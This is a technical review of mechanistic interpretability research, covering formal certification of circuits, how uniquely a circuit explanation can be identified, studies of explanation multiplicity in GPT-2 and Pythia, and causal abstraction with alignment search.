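Hadad, Katz and Bassan, in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a region $\mathcal{Z}$. They start from a few images $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and include every image in which no pixel differs from one of these by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $f_G$ be the full network's output and $f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha)$ the output on $z$ when everything outside the circuit $C$ has the fixed values $\alpha$. The circuit is input-robust, with tolerance $\delta$, if

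$$\| f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

The second guarantee, patching robustness, keeps the input fixed and varies the patched values. These range over $\mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$, the set of all values that the parts outside the circuit take on some input in the region:

$$\| f_C(x_j \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x_j) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(\mathcal{Z}) \text{ and every } x_j.$$

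The third guarantee is minimality, which has four senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network that takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $x_2$. The network combines the outputs of six components with exclusive or ($\oplus$), which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ each copy $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ each compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ always gives 0.

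| Sense of "minimal" | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | $v_1$ |

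The last two examples have no component in common, yet both agree with the network on every input.

### How a verifier certifies a circuit

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that every allowed input satisfies the condition. To use one on circuits, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The condition is that the two outputs differ by at most $\delta$. To check patching robustness, they give the two halves separate inputs and add connections that copy activations from the full network to the components outside the circuit.

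The verifier computes the range of possible values layer by layer. Suppose the input $u$ to a ReLU can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The verifier can replace the ReLU with a straight upper limit, $(u+1)/2$, which allows an output of 0.5 at $u = 0$, where the true output is 0. This slack accumulates across layers. If the final range still satisfies the condition, the verifier has proved the claim. If it doesn't, the violation may be real or come only from the slack, so the verifier treats $u \ge 0$ and $u < 0$ as separate cases, because the ReLU is exactly linear in each. With $n$ such neurons there can be $2^n$ combinations. The exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as networks grow. Hadad and colleagues generally stopped each attempt after 45 seconds and recorded unfinished ones as unknown.

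Their main search algorithm starts with the full network and tries to remove each component in turn. It keeps a removal only if the verifier certifies the smaller circuit, so the final circuit is certified too. This takes one verifier query per component. The search can get stuck when two components cancel each other out, because removing either one alone breaks the agreement, although removing both would preserve it.

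This cannot happen if faithfulness is monotonic, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The search then always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit that lacked some component $c$. When the search tried to remove $c$, the remaining components still included that smaller circuit, so they were faithful by monotonicity, and the search would have removed $c$.

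A further theorem gives conditions for monotonicity. The circuit must meet both robustness guarantees at once, and the region that supplies the patched values (the patching region) must contain the input region. Any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region must also be one that a single input in that region could produce. Under these conditions, adding a component only replaces its patched value with another value that the test already allowed. The last condition is hard to meet because later activations depend on earlier ones, so often no single input could produce a mixture of two runs. If it fails, the certificate of agreement still holds, but the proof of minimality does not.

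Monotonicity also makes it possible to find the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components whose removal breaks the agreement. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. Checking only groups of up to three components gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. Even this limited check took thousands of queries per image on a network of 34 neurons. In some runs, the simple search had already found a circuit as small as the bound.

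### Results on small vision models

For each of four networks, the researchers drew at least 100 batches of three images and searched for one circuit per batch. They compared the certified search with a sampled version that checks agreement only on the three images. Both versions set everything outside the circuit to zero.

| Network | Components | Largest pixel change | Sampled circuits that pass the certified test | Average size, sampled and certified | Time per certified circuit |
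|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average. Its high failure rate is weaker evidence against sampling than it seems, because the search tested no altered images. A search that also tested many altered copies might fail much less often, even without a proof.

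The regions are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in brightness. When Hadad and colleagues enlarged the region for digits to 0.05, no sampled circuit passed, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. A circuit that contains most of the network explains very little. For the aircraft network, certified circuits already needed an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters at 0.01.

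The results also depend on the output measure, as sampled scores do. On digits, 19% of sampled circuits passed when the right class's score had to stay within the tolerance, 73% passed when the top class only had to keep half its lead over the runner-up, and 6% passed when all ten scores had to stay within a looser tolerance.

In the patching experiments, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by zeroing or averaging passed the certified test. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of the checks on photographs. On digits, the certified circuits were smaller than those found by zeroing, averaging 17 neurons rather than 20. This is probably because the patched values come from images almost identical to the original, so they still carry most of the information about it. In one run that required both kinds of robustness, the search removed every component and the empty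 circuit passed, a case the researchers excluded. A proof that covers every value in a narrow range can therefore be a weaker test of a circuit than one patch from a substantially different input.

### Stated requirements with statistical evidence

All these tests compare outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also require the intermediate steps to match. They treat an explanation as a program with one step for each part of the network, together with translations from activations to the program's variables and back. Their four main axioms set conditions that may fail on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

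- **Prefix equivalence:** running the program up to any step gives the same state as translating the network's activation at that point.
- **Component equivalence:** each step, given the network's own translated state, produces the right next state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the program can stand in for the network's first parts, up to any point, without changing the output.
- **Component replaceability:** any single step can stand in for the matching part of the network without changing the output.

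The prefix conditions are necessary because errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 20%.

The axioms specify what an analyst has to show, but the evidence is statistical. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be made true. They concluded that the first layer groups the tokens into clauses and that 34 neurons in the second layer respond to particular assignments of true and false, with strong activity in any one of them being enough for the answer "satisfiable". Their account of the first layer matched the model on every test formula. They report $\varepsilon \approx 0.0000374$, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate given zero failures in 80,000 trials. This bound applies to formulas drawn at random in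 the same way as the test formulas, and the account could still fail on a rare kind of formula.

They described the 34 neurons in two ways, with simple lists of assignments and with more complicated decision trees. Putting the lists into the network changed at most 0.3% of outputs, compared with 1.3% for the trees. Judged by outputs alone, the lists would have seemed better, but they described the neurons less accurately, getting the pattern of active neurons wrong on up to 31% of formulas, compared with up to 18% for the trees.

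Analysts still have to choose when two states count as equal. For a network that does modular addition, the second step of the explanation passed with $\varepsilon = 0.000335$ when states with the same later effects counted as equal, but $\varepsilon$ was 1 when Palumbo and colleagues compared values rounded to one decimal place.

### From pixels to tokens

A pixel can change slightly without visibly changing the picture, but a word can't be changed by a small amount, so researchers who verify transformers usually define the region in the space of vectors that represent words. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) lets the vectors of chosen words move by up to a distance $\varepsilon$. Almost no point in such a region corresponds to a word. If the region is too small to contain another word's vector, the certificate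 covers only the original sentence. If it is large enough to include synonyms, it also includes many vectors that no text produces, and a failure at any of them prevents the proof.

The alternative is a finite list of permitted substitutions. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions, so *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) rejects checking them all as infeasible. For a single attention head, however, a list can be easier to handle than a continuous region. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the exact worst case over listed substitutions can be computed efficiently. When each coordinate can vary within its own range, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. The difficulty comes from multiplying two varying vectors to get an attention score, not from softmax. The efficiency result doesn't extend to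 a circuit with several layers, because a later head's input vectors depend on combinations of earlier tokens.

Ataei also tested bounds on each attention head of GPT-2 small separately. With the vector at the reading position held fixed, the new bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from CROWN, a standard verification method. Liu and colleagues write that verification of whole transformers "still remains at a very early stage". Their tests covered small sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT, a compact language model.

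The main obstacle with GPT-2 small is that each query would have to bound the difference between two copies of a 12-layer transformer, and the bound would get looser at every layer. The simple search would need only 156 queries, one for each of the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which is about twice the number of filters in the photograph network.

One kind of certificate does already reach GPT-2 small, but it concerns the search for a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, randomly delete examples from the dataset, run an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat. A component enters the circuit if the method selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. With deletion probability $p$, this decision provably stays the same after up to

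$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. If $p$ and $\tau$ are both 0.9, $r$ is 4. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, since the shares are estimates from a limited number of runs. On GPT-2 small, including the task with the two names, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections at equal or better accuracy. The proof covers only their stability: Anani and colleagues measured how well the circuits preserve the model's behaviour on test prompts, as in earlier work.

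## Whether a circuit explanation is unique

A verifier can prove that a circuit matches a network on every input in a region, but the proof does not rule out a different circuit that also matches. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that meets the stated criteria. Researchers can measure an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network alone. Even a perfect faithfulness score does not establish identifiability, which also depends on which alternatives researchers allow and which tests they apply.

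### Two routes to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny network to illustrate the problem. The input is one bit, $X$. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$.

Three of the four possible circuits are perfectly faithful when we test each one by setting every node outside it to 0. If the circuit contains only $A$, then $B$ is 0 and the output is still $X$. The same holds for $B$ alone, and keeping both nodes changes nothing. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when $X$ is 1.

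Researchers often prefer the smallest faithful circuit. Here, that preference excludes the circuit with both nodes, which is the most accurate description because the network uses both. It still leaves two candidates, $A$ alone and $B$ alone. No rule that treats the nodes alike can choose between them, since swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged.

Further interventions rule out both smaller circuits. If we set $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0 because its output doesn't depend on $A$. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit containing only $A$ in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result.

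In general, the error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(M),\, S_e(q))\big].$$

Here $q$ is a question about the network $M$, such as what it outputs when $A$ is set to 1. $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation, $D$ measures how far that answer is from the truth, and $\mu$ gives the weight of each question. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. As long as some candidate is correct on every question, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect candidates but never enlarge it. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish two routes, especially if one is active only in certain contexts.

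### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of small networks by searching exhaustively in two directions. Their first example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute the XOR of two bits.

In the first search, Méloux and colleagues started from the network, ran every possible circuit on its own, and kept those that always gave the correct output. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations.

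The second search started from an algorithm. The researchers took two logical formulas equivalent to exclusive or (XOR) and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate results. They required a perfect score under patching, meaning that the output always responded exactly as the formula predicted. Both formulas fitted, in a total of 159 different ways. In another network trained on the same task, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas up to a certain length, and four fitted.

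They call two explanations incompatible if both share a purpose and a kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, the counts probably overstate the disagreement. Two of the four formulas amount to "at least one bit is 1, and not both are" and "it is false that both are 1 or neither is", which are logically equivalent and fit the same neurons once the labels 0 and 1 are swapped. The disagreement about location is more substantial, since the step "at least one bit is 1" fits either of two neurons. Even if the counts shrank a great deal, they could still be far above one.

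The number of explanations also grows quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The figures for the first search are underestimates, because it covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second.

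It is unclear how far this non-uniqueness carries over to language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, which might have a similar effect. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they had limited those layers to three neurons each so that they could search them.

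A theorem in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) suggests that the problem gets worse with size. It shows that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. The idea is that the number of possible circuits grows much faster than the number of distinguishable outputs. Suppose 20 connections each add between 0 and 1 to a score. There are about a million subsets of these connections, each with a total between 0 and 20. If that range is divided into 20,000 intervals of 0.001, at least one interval must contain the totals of more than 50 subsets. Totals that close together lead to the same answer unless the decision is extremely close.

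The theorem concerns which circuits exist, so the only evidence about which ones researchers find comes from experiments. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons of the kind researchers report as circuits in pre-trained language models and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

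### One behaviour analysed 15,840 ways

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Mahale (2026) asks in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether two competent analysts who relied on circuits to describe this logic would file the same description.

The study uses GPT-2 small on a task where the model must continue a sentence with the correct one of two names. Mahale varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the source of the replacement values, the faithfulness measure, the threshold that sets the circuit's size, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published code, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561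 each produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour is located (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). If $n_c$ of the $N$ settings lead to statement $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen settings lead to different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

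This flip rate was 73.2% (95% interval 72.5–73.8%). With nine possible statements, the highest expected rate is about 89%. The most common statement (41.1%) was that a widely distributed circuit in early layers was responsible, followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5%). The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit.

Mahale proposes a rule for when such evidence is stable enough to file. The commonest statement must account for a large enough share of the settings:

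$$\max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated disagreement. The filer first has to list the defensible settings, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The filer also reports the flip rate and how many settings produced nothing. At tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the share would have to reach 95%, 90% and 80%, and 41.1% is well short of all three. Even the vaguest version of the statement, which has only two possible values and is meant for people affected by a decision, reached only 72.9%.

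A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which analysis is right. But the rule measures only whether analyses agree, not whether they are correct. A program that described every circuit as "the model uses attention" would pass at any tolerance. The result also depends on how many options the filer lists under each choice, since every setting counts equally. In this study, one faithfulness measure accounts for 52% of the settings that produced a circuit, because it rejected almost no circuits.

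Circuit size explains much of the instability. The circuits range from 10 connections to 10,000, out of 32,491 in the model. About 18% of all pairs compare a circuit of 10 connections with one of 10,000, and such a pair can't overlap by more than 0.1%, even if the large circuit contains the small one. The two most common statements may not always conflict either, because the 10 most important connections could be in late layers while most of the top 10,000 are in early ones.

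Mahale therefore ran several controls. Fixing the faithfulness measure, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the flip rate to 59.4%. Dropping size from the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size lowered it to 27.1% (25.5–28.6%), but this is an average over very different groups. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections gave the same statement, while the rate among smaller circuits of equal size was still between 34% and 58% with size left in the statement.

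The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. At equal size, the real circuits were more stable than randomly drawn ones, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3%. Overall, random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones looked more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7%, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP in the model and always yields the same statement. The searches pick up something about the model, but not enough to determine even a rough statement about location.

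These results come from one model, one task and one software library. Mahale has registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, a language model of similar size from another family, and considers scale the factor most likely to change the numbers.

### Different circuits with the same behaviour

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also found that circuits vary a great deal, but concluded that the variation hardly matters. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word.

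Makou and colleagues kept the task and the search method fixed and varied how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three samples of prompts for each, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method removes a connection whenever doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. Depending on the model, circuits from different bands shared 37–76% of their connections on average, and circuits from different samples of the same band shared 39–80%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search with a different sample of prompts.

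They then tested whether the connections found in only one band improve accuracy specifically on that band. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other bands was 81–97% as large as the gain on the band itself. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

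A second test used the full models and no circuits. The researchers copied the activation at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time. This shows that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, though they might compute it differently.

These tests might be unable to detect a difference. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model must copy from the prompt after one cue word and answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on the attention heads and the table on the MLPs. In those six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a gain of −6% of that on their own rule. The tests can therefore detect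 two separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is this clean.

In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are", gains on other bands were 94–99%. Makou and colleagues did not look for differences between positions in the text or within single components, so they may have missed specialisation at that scale.

### Where the two results conflict

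Both studies found that searching for a circuit can give many different results. Makou and colleagues say the resulting circuits are versions of one mechanism. Mahale considers this the strongest objection to the flip rate, since it would make the differences between circuits superficial, but rejects it because the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* tend to be right on different prompts.

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
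|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Main task | Choosing between two names | Copying a word |
| What varied | Seven analytic choices | Word frequency and prompt sample |
| Share of the model's connections in a circuit | 0.03–31% | 3–12%, and 31% in the smallest model |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 51–95%, depending on size | 88–96%, and 42% in the smallest model |
| Typical overlap | 4% (median) | 37–80% (averages) |
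| Agreement beyond chance | 0.015 | Near 0 within a band, 0.15–0.27 between bands |

The last row shows Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement to expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 82% by chance, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$.

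The two studies hardly conflict on this measure. Makou and colleagues report that circuits in the four larger models agree on 78–93% of prompts, but the circuits' accuracy would produce 79–93% agreement by chance, so this result does little to support a single mechanism. They take their low kappa values to mean that errors vary from one search to the next without following word frequency, while Mahale takes a similarly low kappa to mean that the circuits are not interchangeable.

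Neither reading follows from kappa alone. An accurate circuit makes few errors, and some of these may come from the replacement values that ablation puts in the rest of the network. Two circuits with the same mechanism could then fail on different prompts. Kappa also considers only whether an answer is right and ignores how strongly the circuit favours it.

Mahale did not repeat the experiment with added connections, which is the stronger evidence for a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues did not vary the ablation method or the faithfulness measure while searching with their main method. They did check a second search method, which selected largely different connections and again showed no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band.

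The differences in design could explain most of the conflict. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten connections, and the smallest circuits are right about half the time, which is no better than guessing if the test only compares the scores of the two names. Circuits this poor don't reproduce the behaviour, so they are not rival explanations of it. Makou and colleagues took all their circuits from one threshold per model, chosen to keep the circuits both small and accurate. Poor circuits probably don't explain all of the conflict, though, because the flip rate in GPT-2 small is still 51–57% among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections, which is 3–6% of the model and within the range that Makou and colleagues studied.

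A decisive experiment would vary all seven analytic choices on one model and one task, and keep only circuits that reach the same high accuracy. From these, it would select pairs that lead to opposite claims, with one circuit crediting early layers and the other late layers. For each pair, it would ablate the connections in the full model that were found only in the first circuit, then those found only in the second, then both sets together.

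If none of these ablations did much harm, the differences between the circuits would be incidental, as Makou and colleagues believe. If each set could be removed alone but removing both broke the behaviour, the model would have two routes, as in the example with $A$ and $B$. If removing one set alone did serious damage, the circuit without it would be missing something that the full model needs. Makou and colleagues say that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show whether a model has independent routes. Their ablations removed whole circuits, and accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero every time. This suggests that the circuits share an essential part, but gives little information about the parts that differ.

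The experiment would also need to ablate connections that belong to other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating one task's circuit of heads and MLPs damages performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but only a small part of each example's circuit recurred from one example to the next.

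Mahale's planned replication would use Pythia-160m, which Makou and colleagues also studied. The two studies would still differ in task, because the replication would keep the task with the two names.

### Doing without uniqueness

Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique. For example, a program can be correctly described in terms of its source code or the processor's instructions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states formally that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so changing the level gives a different interpretation. At the most detailed level, every circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself.

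This answers only part of the objection. Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and type of explanation before they counted how many fit, so most of the rival explanations they found are not descriptions at different levels. They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. On that view, whether rivals matter depends on the use. In the network with nodes $A$ and $B$, either small circuit is enough to predict the output on ordinary inputs, but an engineer who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know about both nodes, because disabling only one changes nothing.

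Others would replace the search for a unique explanation with better statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Interpretability methods can produce similar results on untrained networks with random weights.

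The proposed safeguard is a null model, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism in question. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ networks with, for example, random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on the $b$-th random one, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. Twenty networks are enough to get below 0.05, so the test is practical for methods that run quickly.

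*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to linear probes. On BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on randomly reinitialised versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, probes for the location of places explained about 45% of the variation using the initial word vectors alone. Adding random layers lowered this to 38% by the last layer. The trained layers raised it slightly, and probes on the final layers passed the test. A probe that fails may still be reading real information, but that information could have come from the input words without any learned computation.

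A null model helps researchers avoid finding a mechanism where none exists, but it doesn't help them choose between two explanations that both fit. The circuit with only $A$ and the circuit with only $B$ would each do better than random networks. Similarly, repeating a search on new prompts, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, shows how much the result varies, but a method that always returned $A$ would have no variance and would still miss $B$.

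For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that pass. For the two-node network under the ordinary faithfulness test, this means reporting that either node is sufficient. A list of 45,000 readings of a six-neuron network would be too long to be useful, so larger cases need a summary of what the explanations have in common. One example is the set of connections that Makou and colleagues found in at least three of five conditions. These connections reproduce nearly all of the circuits' performance, and the claim that they matter does not require any single search to have found the only circuit.

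## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

Many researchers want to say that a network carries out a particular algorithm, such as "check whether the first two objects match, then whether the last two do". One definition of this, causal abstraction, requires a mapping from the network to the algorithm under which interventions on the two have matching effects.

### Swapping one variable

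Psychologists use a task in which a child sees two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write the obvious algorithm for this task as a causal graph in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Four input nodes hold the objects. Node $B_1$ is 1 if the first two objects match, and $B_2$ is 1 if the last two match. The output node gives "yes" if $B_1$ equals $B_2$. The graph shows what each node depends on, so we can work out what would happen if a node had a different value.

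An interchange intervention sets a node to the value it has on another input, the source. Suppose the base input is circle, circle, square, triangle. Then $B_1$ is 1, $B_2$ is 0, and the answer is "no". The first two objects in the source input are a circle and a star, so its $B_1$ is 0. Putting the source's $B_1$ into the base run makes both nodes 0, and the answer changes to "yes".

If a network implements this algorithm, some part of its activation should play the role of $B_1$. Copying that part from the source run into the base run should then change the network's answer to "yes" as well. This is ordinary patching, except that the algorithm predicts the result of every swap. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the prediction is right:

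$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\big[N(b;\, B_1 \leftarrow s) = A(b;\, B_1 \leftarrow s)\big].$$

Here $b$ and $s$ are randomly drawn base and source inputs, and $N$ and $A$ are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap. If there are only two possible answers, guessing scores about 50%. A score of 100% for every variable means every swap has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues used this standard when they found several algorithms that fit one small network.

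It remains to say which part of the activation holds $B_1$. Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network in which this is easy. One neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, so both are zero exactly when the first two inputs are equal, and the pair of neurons holds $B_1$. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that translates an activation into a new list of numbers of the same length. They assign some of the new numbers to $B_1$, swap those, and translate back:

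$$\hat h = \phi^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\phi(h_b) + D\,\phi(h_s)\big).$$

$D$ keeps the numbers assigned to $B_1$ and sets the rest to zero, while $I - D$ does the opposite. The network then continues its computation from $\hat h$ instead of $h_b$.

### Searching for a map

Researchers usually find $\phi$ with distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. The method restricts $\phi$ to rotations of the activation space, so each variable occupies a few directions instead of a few neurons. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of directions for each variable.

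The search starts from an arbitrary rotation. At each step it draws a base and a source input, computes the output $y^*$ that the algorithm would give after the swap, and makes the swap in the network. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce

$$-\log p(y^* \mid b, \hat h),$$

which makes the network more likely to output $y^*$. The network's own weights never change. Afterwards the researcher measures IIA on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

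On the task with two pairs of objects, researchers could not match the variables to groups of neurons in a trained network, but could match them after a rotation. In the original paper, rotations also gave perfect alignments for variables representing whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "animal"). Unlike the equality variable, the entailment variable broke down into separate representations of the two words, so a perfect alignment can miss finer structure. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed one of the manual choices by learning how many directions each variable needs, and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters.

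The restriction to rotations reflects the linear representation hypothesis. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it.

### Any algorithm that solves the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task has a perfect alignment with any network that solves the same task and meets four other conditions. The definition then cannot distinguish between these algorithms. The theorem covers the kind of intervention researchers use in practice, in which every swapped value comes from a real input.

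A very small network illustrates how the proof works. It takes two bits, copies them into an activation of two numbers, and outputs 1 if the first number is above 0.5, so its output is always the first bit. A more roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes $v$, which is 1 if the two bits differ. It then outputs $v$ if the second bit is 0, and the opposite of $v$ if the second bit is 1. This algorithm gives the right answer on all four inputs, although the network never computes whether the bits differ.

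| Input | Activation | Output | $v$ | Code under $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 01 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (2, 2) |
| 10 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| 11 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (4, 4) |

The map $\phi$ replaces each activation with a code in which either number alone identifies the input. Here, the first number represents $v$. With 00 as the base and 01 as the source, the algorithm combines $v = 1$ from the source with the base's second bit, 0, and outputs 1. In the network, replacing the first number of the base's code with the source's produces the code (2, 1). No input has this code, so whoever constructs the map can choose which activation it translates back to. Any unused activation that makes the network output 1 works, such as (0.9, 0.3).

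There are twelve mixed codes like this one. Each gets its own unused activation on the side of 0.5 that the algorithm requires, so the score is 100%. The same construction would work for any other algorithm that outputs the first bit. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer, and the small example shows the role of each of the proof's five premises.

| Premise | Why the proof needs it | Does it hold in language models? |
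|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | There are always unused activations left for mixed codes | Yes, since a text is a finite string from a finite vocabulary |
| No layer loses information about the input | Every input needs its own code | Probably, apart from rounding |
| Every output is reachable from every layer | Each mixed code needs an activation with the right output | Mostly |
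| The algorithm's steps fit the network's order of computation | Each variable needs a place after those it depends on, with a number to spare in each layer | Yes for short algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Without a swap, $\phi$ and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer | Rarely on every input |

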